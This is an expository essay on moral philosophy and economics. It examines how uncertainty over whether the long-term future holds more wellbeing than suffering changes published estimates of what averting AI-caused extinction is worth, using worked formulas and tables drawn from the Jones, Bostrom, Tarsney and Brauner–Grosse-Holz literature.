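# Uncertainty about whether the long-term future is good or bad, and what it does to the value of averting AI extinction

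## How the value of the future enters an estimate of what averting AI extinction is worth

Many AI researchers and some heads of AI companies think that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and economists and philosophers have tried to estimate what preventing it would be worth. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all the human lives that would have followed over the next thousands or millions of years. Those future lives account for the largest part of the value in estimates that include them. Such estimates usually assume that the future lives would be good on the whole. If they would contain more suffering than wellbeing, the same calculation would give survival a negative value. People disagree about the "sign of the future", which means whether the expected total value of the long-term future, compared with no future, is positive, negative or indeterminate.

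*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The paper uses this figure in a model where AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Counting only people already alive, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

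Jones then added a term for future generations. Adding one generation as large as today's population, with each new life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, triples the benefit of survival and raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP. Jones tried zero and a positive value for this term but not a negative one, though the term can be negative. By Jones's approximate rule, spending stops being worthwhile once the benefit of survival falls below about a third of its original level. A future generation with lives bad enough to cancel about two-thirds of the value of the lives now at risk would reduce the best level of spending to zero, even if the danger to people alive today were unchanged.

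### The formula

The expected value of a situation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose humanity dies out with probability p. Write P for the value of the years that people now alive still have ahead of them, F for the value of everything that comes after them if humanity survives, and E for the value of whatever exists if it does not. The expected value of the whole is then

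(1 − p) × (P + F) + p × E.

An action that lowers p by some amount Δp moves that much probability from the outcome worth E to the outcome worth P + F. So the action is worth

Δp × (P + F − E).

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, define the long-run value of averting extinction as the value of a future in which humanity's descendants settle space minus the value of what follows extinction. The formula leaves out the cost of the action and any good or harm it does apart from reducing extinction risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these other effects matter a good deal, since much work against extinction also promotes peace and cooperation between countries.

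It is common to set E to zero, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) does so by stipulation for the extinction of all Earth-originating life. But an AI takeover (a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, with or without human extinction) may leave a long-lived civilisation behind. E then depends on the value of that civilisation and need not be zero. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill raise this point in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), and the philosophy preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) quotes and discusses the passage.

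Estimating F requires moral assumptions as well as forecasts. Most of the estimates rest on the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On this view, adding a happy life makes the world better and adding a miserable one makes it worse, no matter when the life begins. Someone who thinks that only people already alive count can ignore F, including the question of whether it is positive or negative.

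Adding up welfare also requires a zero point. A year of life has zero welfare if it is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a year without any experience, which is roughly like dreamless sleep. A year below zero is worse than nothing for that person, but they may still have good reasons to go on living, such as children or the hope of recovery. The zero point is hard to locate on an actual scale. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a study that asked Americans how happy they were at moments in their daily lives, with an average answer of 65 out of 100. The average moment is good if the neutral point is 50 but slightly bad if it is 70, and the study's average doesn't show which is right. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most human lives today are probably above zero, but they warn that people may call a life worth living for reasons other than its welfare, and that optimism may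 bias their answers.

The last input is the suffering weight, the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering of the same intensity. Suppose the average year of a future contains 0.8 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering. With a weight of 1, that year has a net value of 0.7. With a weight of 8 the net value is zero, and with a weight of 10 it is −0.2, so two people who agree on every fact about this future can still disagree about whether it is good or bad.

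### A worked example

Suppose an action cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. Eight billion people are alive and each would lose 50 years to extinction, so P is 4×10^11 life-years if each of those years is good. Suppose also that the future holds 10^16 life-years, a figure from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years, about as long as the early human species *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the product down. The figure is modest for this literature because it excludes space settlement and digital minds (computer systems whose experiences matter morally, if such systems are possible).

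Call the average welfare of those future years w, on a scale where 1 is a good year and 0 is the zero point, and leave E at zero. The action is then worth

0.001 × (4×10^11 + 10^16 × w)

good life-years. The result depends on w as follows.

| Average welfare w | From people now alive | From the future | Total, in good life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×10^8 | 10^13 | about 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 4×10^8 | 10^11 | about 10^11 |
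| 0 | 4×10^8 | 0 | 4×10^8 |
| −0.00004 | 4×10^8 | −4×10^8 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 4×10^8 | −10^11 | about −10^11 |
| −1 | 4×10^8 | −10^13 | about −10^13 |

At w = 0 the action is still well worth taking, because it saves the equivalent of 8 million people who each have 50 years left to live. Using the same $10 million per life as Jones, Forethought estimates that the United States alone should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of this size in the risk that everyone in the country dies. But those 8 million lives are worth very little compared with a good future, only about 0.004% of the total at w = 1.

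The action does more harm than good once w falls below −0.00004. This threshold is so close to zero because the future in the example contains 25,000 years of life for every year that someone now alive stands to lose, and 1/25,000 is 0.00004. A year at −0.00004 is worse than a neutral year by about the value of 21 minutes of good life. Nobody would notice such a difference within a single life, but over 10^16 years it adds up to everything that eight billion people would lose. If every future year is either good (1) or equally bad (−1), the action does more harm than good once bad years make up more than 50.002% of the total. Similarly, an average of +0.00004 is enough to double the action's value.

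The value of future lives affects the estimate less when the future is smaller. If humanity lasted only one more century after the present generation, at 10 billion people, the future would hold 10^12 life-years, and the action would be harmful only if w were below −0.4. Discounting has a similar effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that counting each year for 1% to 5% less than the one before reduces the benefits of preventing extinction by three to five orders of magnitude, mostly by shrinking the value of the distant future. Whether the future is good or bad is therefore mainly a problem for people who expect a very long future and give its inhabitants full weight.

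The number w is an expected value, because nobody knows which future will come about. It can be negative even if the future will probably be good. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a mildly good future, with an average of 0.1, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, with an average of −1, both with the same number of life-years. Then w is 0.09 − 0.10, or −0.01, and the action in the example does harm on the scale of 10^11 good life-years. Forecasting the sign of w therefore requires estimating how good or bad the possible futures are, as well as how likely they are.

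Laypeople also consider the length and quality of the future when they judge how bad extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a British sample to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, 23% thought that the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share rose to 50% when participants were reminded that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% when they were told that this future would be long and better than today in every conceivable way. No version described a bad future, so the study doesn't show how far participants would follow the formula when the future's value is negative.

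### Four states of opinion

A person who thinks about the sign of the future may come to rest in one of four places.

If the future is good in expectation, as some hold, then w is clearly above zero and the action in the example is worth far more than its benefit to people now alive. Even at w = 0.1, it is worth 10^12 good life-years.

Others hold that the expected future is bad. If its average value is −0.1, averting extinction does about as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. This conclusion concerns only one term in the total value of averting extinction. People who accept it can still object to extinction for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the rights of those who would die, and can still care a lot about making the future less bad.

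One can also hold that the good and bad in the future roughly balance, which is a definite estimate that w is about zero. *Axiological Cluelessness* illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin that pays a billion dollars on heads and costs a billion on tails. The possible gain and loss each contribute 500 million dollars to the expected value and cancel, so the bet is worth less than a modest deal with a 90% chance of winning ten dollars and a 10% chance of losing ten, which is worth 8 dollars. Similarly, a future that might be magnificent or dreadful with equal probability, and to an equal degree, adds nothing to the expected value of the action. The 4×10^8 life-years of people now alive still count, and they are a plain reason to take it.

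Finally, someone may hold that the evidence does not support any single value of w, including zero, but at most a range, perhaps from −0.3 to 0.3. (Philosophers describe this state of mind with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.) The action is then worth anything from about −3×10^12 to 3×10^12 good life-years. Including the people now alive raises both ends of that range by 4×10^8, which is far too little to lift the lower end above zero, so the calculation gives no reason either to take the action or to refrain from it.

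It is easy to slide from having no idea whether the far future is good or bad to treating the two as equally likely, and some think this step is sound. *Axiological Cluelessness* makes it explicitly, using the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities the evidence does not separate should get equal probabilities. Good and bad futures then cancel out, and the estimate depends only on the lives of people now alive. Those who reject the rule in this case still have no estimate.

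The difference shows up when a little evidence arrives. In the version of the example where the whole future is either good (1) or equally bad (−1), suppose a new finding raises the probability of the good future by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who had put that probability at exactly 50%, w rises from 0 to 0.002, and the future alone now adds 2×10^10 good life-years to the action's value, fifty times what everyone alive today contributes. For someone whose w ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, the range becomes −0.298 to 0.302, so w could still be positive or negative.

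## What published estimates assume about the sign, and why

Most of the best-known estimates of the value of averting extinction assume that the average welfare of future years, w, is positive. The older ones count future people or future years and treat each one as a gain. Economic models of AI assign extinction a welfare of zero and use a utility function (a formula that converts consumption into welfare) that gives survivors a positive value. Some estimates leave out future generations, and their results depend much less on the sign of w.

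### Counting lives and years

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the nearby galaxies. If settlers used the stars' energy to run digital minds, an average star could support the equivalent of about 10^25 human lives at a time. Bostrom explicitly assumes that these lives would be worth living and considers this a weak assumption. Most people think that present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably give its members at least the minimum needed for a worthwhile life. But a civilisation able to do this might still fail to do it for many of its members.

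In 2013 Bostrom repeated the exercise with a much smaller future, in which humanity stays on Earth for a billion years and builds no digital minds. About 10^16 people could live in that future, so lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, saves 100 million lives in expectation. *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes this passage as an example of using the number of lives to represent their value, without stating the assumption that this value is positive.

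Bostrom's 2013 figure is for existential risk, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development. On this definition, a civilisation permanently stuck in misery has suffered an existential catastrophe, so work that lowers existential risk prevents some bad futures as well as extinction. The positive sign is easier to defend for this work than for work that only keeps humanity alive, so an estimate made for the first doesn't necessarily apply to the second.

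In a 2013 thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead counted years of civilisation instead of lives. He put humanity's expected lifespan at 10 billion years, so cutting a risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. He judged that gain to be worth at least a hundred times as much as doubling how well a given period goes, which fits the arithmetic if the period is a century. The comparison assumes a positive sign on both sides, because extra years are a gain only if they are good, and doubling a century's value is an improvement only if that value is positive.

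Greaves and MacAskill state the assumption as a condition of their result. If people on average have lives of significantly positive welfare, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives on their restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, and 10^16 lives on their main estimate of 10^24. *Axiological Cluelessness* objects that the estimate includes only humans, and that the condition has to hold on average for as long as humanity lasts, which is 100 million years in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, a billion in Bostrom's and 10 billion in Beckstead's.

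Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biosecurity is a price, in dollars per life-year saved:

C / (N × L × R).

The cost per life-year saved is C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of extinction events in the coming century without it, L is the number of life-years such an event would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk the programme removes. The estimate assumes that $250 billion removes at least 1% of the risk. With L at 10^16 and N between 1.6 × 10^−6 and 0.02, a life-year costs between $1,600 and 13 cents.

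L is a count of years, so it is positive whatever those years are like, and the published formula gives the same price whether they are good or bad. Dividing the price by w would account for their quality. At w = 0.01, the lowest price rises from 13 cents to about $12.50, which is still very cheap compared with most ways of saving lives. If w is negative, the spending does harm.

Another model goes back to Toby Ord, David Thorstad and Thomas Adamczewski. Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research group Rethink Priorities extended it in 2023. In the simplest version of the model, every century is worth v, and humanity dies out in each century with probability r. If humanity survives this century, the expected total value, including this century, is v/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r, or f × v. Removing 1%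 of the risk is therefore worth 1% of one century's value, whatever the size of the risk. Muñoz Morán's extension lets v grow over time and lets r change, which can raise the result by many orders of magnitude. The sign of the result depends only on v. If v is negative, removing 1% of the risk in the simplest version makes the expected future worse by 1% of the size of v.

### Tarsney's test of predictability

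In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examined whether the far future is too unpredictable to improve on purpose. He compared two ways of spending $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs; one QALY is a year in good health). Pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumed that all of humanity's labour over that period could raise this chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14.

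Survival is then worth 6 billion QALYs a year on Earth and, once space settlement begins, 300 million a year for each star. The benefit lasts until a later event cancels the difference survival made, such as another extinction or the rise of a new civilisation that would have replaced humanity had it died out. On these figures, the research beats the supplements if the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.0135%.

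Tarsney assumed that an average star supports 300 million people. The estimate is positive because he gave each of them one QALY a year, the value of a happy life today. In a note, Tarsney adds that the figures leave out animals, whose welfare could raise or lower the value of each star.

The assumption matters most where Tarsney allows for uncertainty. Even if there is only one chance in a thousand that humanity ever settles space, and then one in a million that each star supports the 10^25 happy digital lives of Bostrom's estimate, the research is about a thousand times better than the supplements. Tarsney points out in a footnote that the value per star can be negative, so the argument holds only if the other possibilities are not bad on average. This condition is demanding, because a one-in-a-million chance of as many equally miserable lives per star would exactly cancel the happy ones.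 If that chance were higher by even one part in a thousand trillion, the expected value of each star would be negative.

### Economic models of AI

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Notes on a talk Jones gave about the model (Markus Academy, 2023) describe the goal as the probability of survival multiplied by the utility from consumption. Extinction therefore has a value of zero.

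The main example assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Jones sets the value of a year of life from what people pay to avoid dangers, which makes a year today worth about six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility (on which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare), the planner chooses the number of years T that maximises

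e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is the survivors' welfare. Their product is largest at T = 40, when the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. Stanford GSB, Jones's business school, summarizes the result as people accepting a substantial chance that AI ends humanity.

The answer changes a lot if extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. Houlden (2024), in a summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, describes two such versions of the model, which cap the welfare of a year at 7 and 6.5 however rich people become. With the cap at 7, the best period of use is about four and a half years, and the risk is about 4%.

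In every version, a year of life starts at a value of 6 and can only rise for survivors, so no future in which people survive is rated worse than death. The results also depend heavily on that starting value. If a year of life today were worth 3 instead of 6, the planner with logarithmic utility would use AI for 70 years and accept a 50% risk, because extinction would destroy less value.

The utility function in Jones's 2025 paper on spending, u(c) = ū − 1/c, could in principle fall below zero. Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's and ū is a constant. Jones uses the $10 million figure to value an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. That is 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years of life, so ū is about 5.5. Welfare therefore reaches zero when consumption drops to 18% of its present level, and survivors poorer than that would be worse off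 than dead. Consumption never falls close to that level in the model, because AI makes people richer.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. On average the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The value of a life varied only from $5 million to $15 million, so the simulations include uncertainty about the danger and about the effectiveness of safety spending, but every run assumes that survival is good.

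Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explicitly restrict utility to non-negative values. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies, and never let it fall below 1. Utility is zero at 1 and positive above it. They call this restriction essential to their exercise, because death has a utility of zero. Elsewhere they write that "humankind is always better off alive".

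Growiec and Prettner ask what probability of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for an AI that is aligned with human interests and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and fairly strong aversion to risk, the answer is about 0.28%. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but its table gives the probability as 0.0028.) It rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with the strongest aversion to risk they consider. They prefer the lower figures and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

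Some of the futures they describe could be worse than extinction. They mention people losing all agency and purpose, and "physical or mental suffering from living in a dystopian world" under AI rule. They group permanent disempowerment with extinction as "doom", and when they calculate the effects of a misaligned AI they score it at zero. In their equation the planner accepts a probability p of misalignment as long as

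(1 − p) × A ≥ B,

where A is the value of a future with aligned AI and B the value of a future without such AI. Suppose a misaligned AI kept people alive in a world as bad as the aligned one is good, so that it scored −A instead of zero. The highest acceptable p would then be half as large, 0.14% instead of 0.28%. A negative value in this place strengthens the case for AI safety. It weakens the case only if it belongs to the future that safety work would bring about, and Growiec and Prettner fix that value above zero as well. (Whether a future under AI control would in fact be bad is a separate dispute.)

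### Estimates that count only people now alive

Jones's baseline leaves out later generations, so its estimate of 15.8% of GDP would be the same even if everyone born after the danger had passed were miserable.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider spending less than $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume these measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year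 for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only people who already exist, and reaches a much less cautious conclusion. Without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), an average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once raises life expectancy if

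(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everybody. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then weights the years before and after the launch by quality of life. He stipulates that both weights are positive, so he doesn't consider the case where life after the launch is bad. With equal weights the limit stays at 97%, and if life after the launch is twice as good it rises to 98.6%.

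To include a bad outcome, suppose that people who survive the launch face a probability b of a life as bad as the good one is good, and just as long. The highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 86% when b is 40%, and to zero when b is 48.6%. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds with a considerable chance of a bad outcome, but not with an even chance. The long lifespans also reintroduce the problem of the sign, which the estimate had avoided. The more life superintelligence adds, the more it matters whether that life is good, even if nobody else is ever born. Eight billion people with 40 years each have 3.2 × 10^11 years ahead of them, and with 1,400 years each they have 1.1 × 10^13.

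Jones's baseline and the case for Shulman and Thornley's package also depend on survivors' own lives staying worth living. Both infer the value of a life from how people behave now, for example from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Those choices reflect how much people value the lives they now expect to lead, but life after advanced AI arrives might be better or worse. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the package still pays for itself until the lives it saves lose 38% of their assumed value. On their less cautious inputs, the threshold is about 95%.

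Leaving out later generations weakens the conclusion. A benefit of $646 billion, or even $8 trillion, is a good reason to spend $400 billion, but it can't justify the enormous sacrifices that counting 10^16 future lives would. Shulman and Thornley regard this as an advantage. They think voters would reject a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much. They still want governments to fund projects that mainly help the far future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only up to the amount present people are willing to pay.

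Leaving the future out also doesn't answer someone who thinks it will be bad. On the total view, the package affects everyone who will ever live, so someone who expects those lives to be miserable will still consider it harmful. Shulman and Thornley show that a government can act without first settling that dispute, but the dispute matters as much as before for an individual who accepts the total view.

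The table sets out the estimates with the place where the positive sign enters.

| Estimate | What stands for the future's value | Where the positive sign enters | Does the author state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Lives across nearby galaxies | Lives assumed worthwhile | Yes, with a reason |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10^16 lives | Each life counts as a gain | Implicit in the passage on lives |
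| Beckstead | 10 billion years of civilisation | Each year counts as a gain | Implicit in the comparison of years |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 10^16 life-years | Each year counts as a gain | Implicit in the formula |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10^14 to 10^24 lives | Average welfare significantly positive | Yes, as a condition |
| Tarsney | QALYs per star per year | One QALY per person per year | Partly, in notes |
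| Jones, on growth and risk | Utility of survivors | A year of life today scores 6, death 0 | Through the value of life |
| Jones, on spending | Remaining life of people now alive | $10 million per life | Through the value of life |
| Growiec and Prettner | Discounted utility of consumption | Consumption never below subsistence | Yes |
| Shulman and Thornley | Willingness to pay for safety | At least $7 million per life | Through the value of life |
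| Bostrom, 2026 | Quality-adjusted years of people now alive | Both quality weights positive | Yes |

### Why the positive sign is so common

Some authors were testing a different objection and wanted to hold everything else fixed. In a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) sets aside disputes about ethics and value because they have little to do with whether anyone can predict the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the same reason for starting with precise probabilities for everything relevant, valuing each future by its total welfare and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

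This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but the sign depends on how people and other beings will live as well as on ethics. On other factual questions, Tarsney leans towards assumptions that make the case for long-term work harder to make. A pessimistic assumption about future quality of life could have reversed the result, while pessimism about most other inputs only makes it smaller.

Authors also cite simplicity. Tarsney leaves out animal welfare for this reason, while noting that it could count in either direction. Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status and other unusual possibilities because, though relevant and important, they would obscure some simpler points. Digital minds could make up most of a very large future, so leaving them out removes much of what the sign depends on. This matters less in a paper about people who already exist.

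Another reason is the belief that life has been getting better and will continue to. *Axiological Cluelessness* sets out this argument, then questions it. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and more people have clean water, enough food and decent housing. Moral concern may also have widened from the tribe to all of humanity, as the philosopher Peter Singer argues. Anyone who projects these trends forward will expect a good future. The weak point is the length of the projection. The same paper cites evidence that the accuracy of expert political forecasts falls towards chance within about five years, while the estimates need the trend to hold, on average, for at least 100 million years. Tarsney notes that those forecasts stayed somewhat better than chance, but that falls far short of supporting a projection over millions of years.

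Economic modellers have a further reason, which comes from their method. In most economics the zero point of utility doesn't matter, because adding 10 to the welfare of every outcome doesn't change how the outcomes rank. But when one of the outcomes is death, the modeller has to decide how good a year of life is compared with no life at all. In Jones's function, the constant ū reflects that decision.

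Economists usually take the number from the value of a statistical life, which they estimate by observing what people pay for smoke alarms and airbags, or by asking them. Most people will pay something to lower their risk of dying, so the average is positive. The method was designed to price small changes in risk for people who want to go on living, and it works well for that. It can't identify a life that is worse than death for the person living it, because people in that position may still want to live for other reasons, and because an average of several million dollars per life doesn't show the exceptions. It also can't measure the preferences of people who don't exist yet. When Jones prices a future generation in multiples of a present life, he uses present Americans' willingness to pay as a proxy for the welfare of strangers in an unknown world. Jones acknowledges that putting a number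 on that welfare raises complicated philosophical issues.

Counts of future lives or years also can't represent a future with negative value, because a count can't be negative. A writer who wants to show that the future is very large naturally counts the people in it, and that number looks like a measure of value even when nobody has argued that it is one. Forethought's model goes beyond counting by multiplying the chance of survival by how well the future goes if we survive, but it also assumes a positive sign.

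Critics have suggested that bias plays a part. Magnus Vinding, whom Shulman and Thornley cite as a writer on the long-term future who prioritizes preventing suffering, argues in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) that wishful thinking and a reluctance to contemplate extreme suffering lead people to neglect it. Selection may also have an effect, since people who expect a bad future have less reason to estimate the value of securing it. Both suggestions are plausible conjectures about motives, but the models can be explained without them. Jones would have arrived at a positive value of life by following standard practice, whatever Jones privately thought of the future. Proof of bias also would not show that the assumption of a positive future is wrong, because people can hold a true belief for poor reasons.

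## The view that the expected future is good

Some writers have argued, rather than assumed, that the expected future is good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz published the most detailed argument in 2018, based on what the people or machines that shape the future will want. They argue that most people try to get things that are good for themselves and sometimes for others, and that hardly anyone wants misery for its own sake. In their view, as technology improves, those who control it can make more of the world the way they want it, so they can be expected to deliberately create far more happiness than suffering.

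Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tried a simpler method, which was to imagine today's humans and animals spreading to other planets. Whether that future looked good or bad depended on how much weight they gave to animals. Their more abstract argument from preferences covers futures in which Earth's descendants settle space, including those in which an AI has taken over, because nearly everyone who might ever live would live in such a future. The argument assumes the total view or something close to it.

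### What future agents will want

Better tools make it easier to help others. Someone who finds a badly injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home. Better tools also make it easier to do harm, whether people intend the harm, as with weapons, or just don't care about it. Future agents will probably have much more powerful tools than ours, so a great deal depends on their preferences.

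Some of those preferences will concern more than the agent's own situation. In a war, people may want enemy soldiers dead so that they can take the enemy's land. They may also hate the enemy enough to want them to suffer even when there is nothing to gain from it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this second desire an "other-regarding" preference, a term that also covers kindness and purely aesthetic wishes. Such preferences matter because many future beings may have no power, and their lives will depend on what the powerful want for them.

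Competition might eliminate other-regarding preferences. Altruism probably evolved in small tribes, where helping a neighbour usually meant helping a relative. Agents who can calculate the benefits of cooperation could cooperate only as much as benefits them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Paul Christiano's reply that competition favours patience over selfishness, since an altruist who cares about the distant future also has reason to survive and gather power. They also cite Carl Shulman's argument that in a race to settle space, altruists would be only slightly slower than agents who care about nothing but expansion. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that altruism may survive but doubts that it will gain influence, because humane values have only mild control over the world today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude only that there is a considerable probability that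 a considerable share of future preferences will be other-regarding.

They then compare these preferences with our "reflected" preferences, the ones we would hold after thinking about ethics under ideal conditions. Future preferences are parallel to ours if the two agree, anti-parallel if future agents value exactly what we would consider bad, and orthogonal if each side is neutral about what the other cares about.

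Future agents who think seriously about ethics will be in a better position to do so than we are, because they will probably be more intelligent, have more time, and know more about what other beings experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect their conclusions to be closer to ours than to the opposite of ours. Other agents may never reflect, for example if humanity loses control to an AI or if human values drift at random. Their preferences will most likely be unrelated to ours, because the range of possible preferences is vast and the exact opposite of ours is a tiny part of it. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is indifferent to whether people are happy.

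This reasoning works well for random preferences, but human preferences are not random. Sadism, hatred and revenge already exist, and they directly oppose a welfare-based ethics because they aim to harm others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore also need the factual claim that kind preferences greatly outnumber cruel ones among humans. They point out that most people would rather have everyone happy if it cost nothing, and that societies ban hurting people but not helping them. Such bans give the majority extra influence. If 5% of a society wants to torment some group and 95% objects, fewer than 5% will usually do it, because they would be punished. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the ratio of kind to cruel preferences is hard to measure. Elsewhere in the article, in a rough calculation they label as wild guesses, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic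 aims as on opposed ones.

### Powerful agents and powerless beings

The argument is most convincing for powerful agents. They will want good lives and have the means to get them. The main danger is conflict, but even agents who don't care about each other usually do better by compromising, because war wastes resources. A civilisation that has avoided extinction long enough to settle space has probably also learned to coordinate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the welfare of powerful agents will be positive on a large majority of welfarist views (views on which only the welfare of sentient beings matters).

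Powerless beings could far outnumber powerful ones. They might include farmed animals, insects that settlers release on other planets, and digital minds used for work, experiments or entertainment. If their owners are indifferent to them, their welfare depends on how they feel by default.

Animals' lives may be bad by default. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much, so evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Pleasure also has to fade, or an animal would never stop eating. Nobody knows whether digital minds would have a similar imbalance, since evolution wouldn't have shaped them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think their designers could remove most suffering and keep most of the productivity, so even a little concern for such minds would prevent much of their suffering. Removing it would be much harder if suffering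 turned out to be important for doing the work.

Future agents could also build minds solely to be happy or miserable. Human bodies produce happiness inefficiently, because the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and few of those experiences are intense. Minds built for bliss might produce orders of magnitude more happiness from the same resources, and minds built for agony might produce as much suffering. If so, these minds would largely determine whether the future is good, and the side effects on workers and animals would matter much less. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect many more blissful minds than tormented ones, because they think altruists will far outnumber sadists.

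A small calculation shows how much depends on efficiency. Suppose altruists control 4% of the future's resources and sadists 0.1%, which matches the guess of 40 to 1, and indifferent agents control the other 95.9%. Each unit of resources yields one unit of happiness for the altruists and one unit of suffering for the sadists. The indifferent agents cause x units of net suffering per unit of resources as a side effect. With a suffering weight of k, the net value is

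0.04 − k × (0.001 + 0.959x).

The table gives the result for three values of x and three suffering weights. Two of the weights, 4 and 10, are the ends of the approximate range that MacAskill (2025) arrives at in *Better Futures* after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right.

| Efficiency of purpose-built minds compared with side effects | Suffering weight 1 | Suffering weight 4 | Suffering weight 10 |
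|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (x = 0.1) | −0.057 | −0.348 | −0.929 |
| 100 times (x = 0.01) | 0.029 | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| 1,000 times (x = 0.001) | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

If purpose-built minds are 1,000 times as efficient, 4% of the resources is enough to make the future good even when suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. If they are only ten times as efficient, the side effects of indifference dominate at every weight in the table. The sadists make little difference in most of these cases. The shares are invented, apart from the 40 to 1 ratio. The side effects of indifference could also be neutral or good, in which case the future is good at all three weights.

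Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect good futures to contain more net value than bad ones contain net disvalue, so their argument doesn't require most futures to be good. They expect agents in a good future to spend heavily on things we would value, while agents in a bad one would be mostly selfish or indifferent and would spend very little on producing suffering efficiently. A bad future's value would therefore be much closer to zero.

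### MacAskill's comparison of the best and worst futures

William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares the best possible future ("eutopia") with the worst ("anti-eutopia"). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that some people systematically pursue good things because they are good, while very few pursue bad things because they are bad. Most harm, in his view, comes from self-interest or from people who wrongly believe they are doing good.

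It is fairly easy to imagine how eutopia could come about. Humanity deals with the most serious risks, deliberates for a long time about what is valuable, and then tries to produce it. For anti-eutopia to come about in the same way, everybody would have to agree to make the worst possible world, which is very hard to believe.

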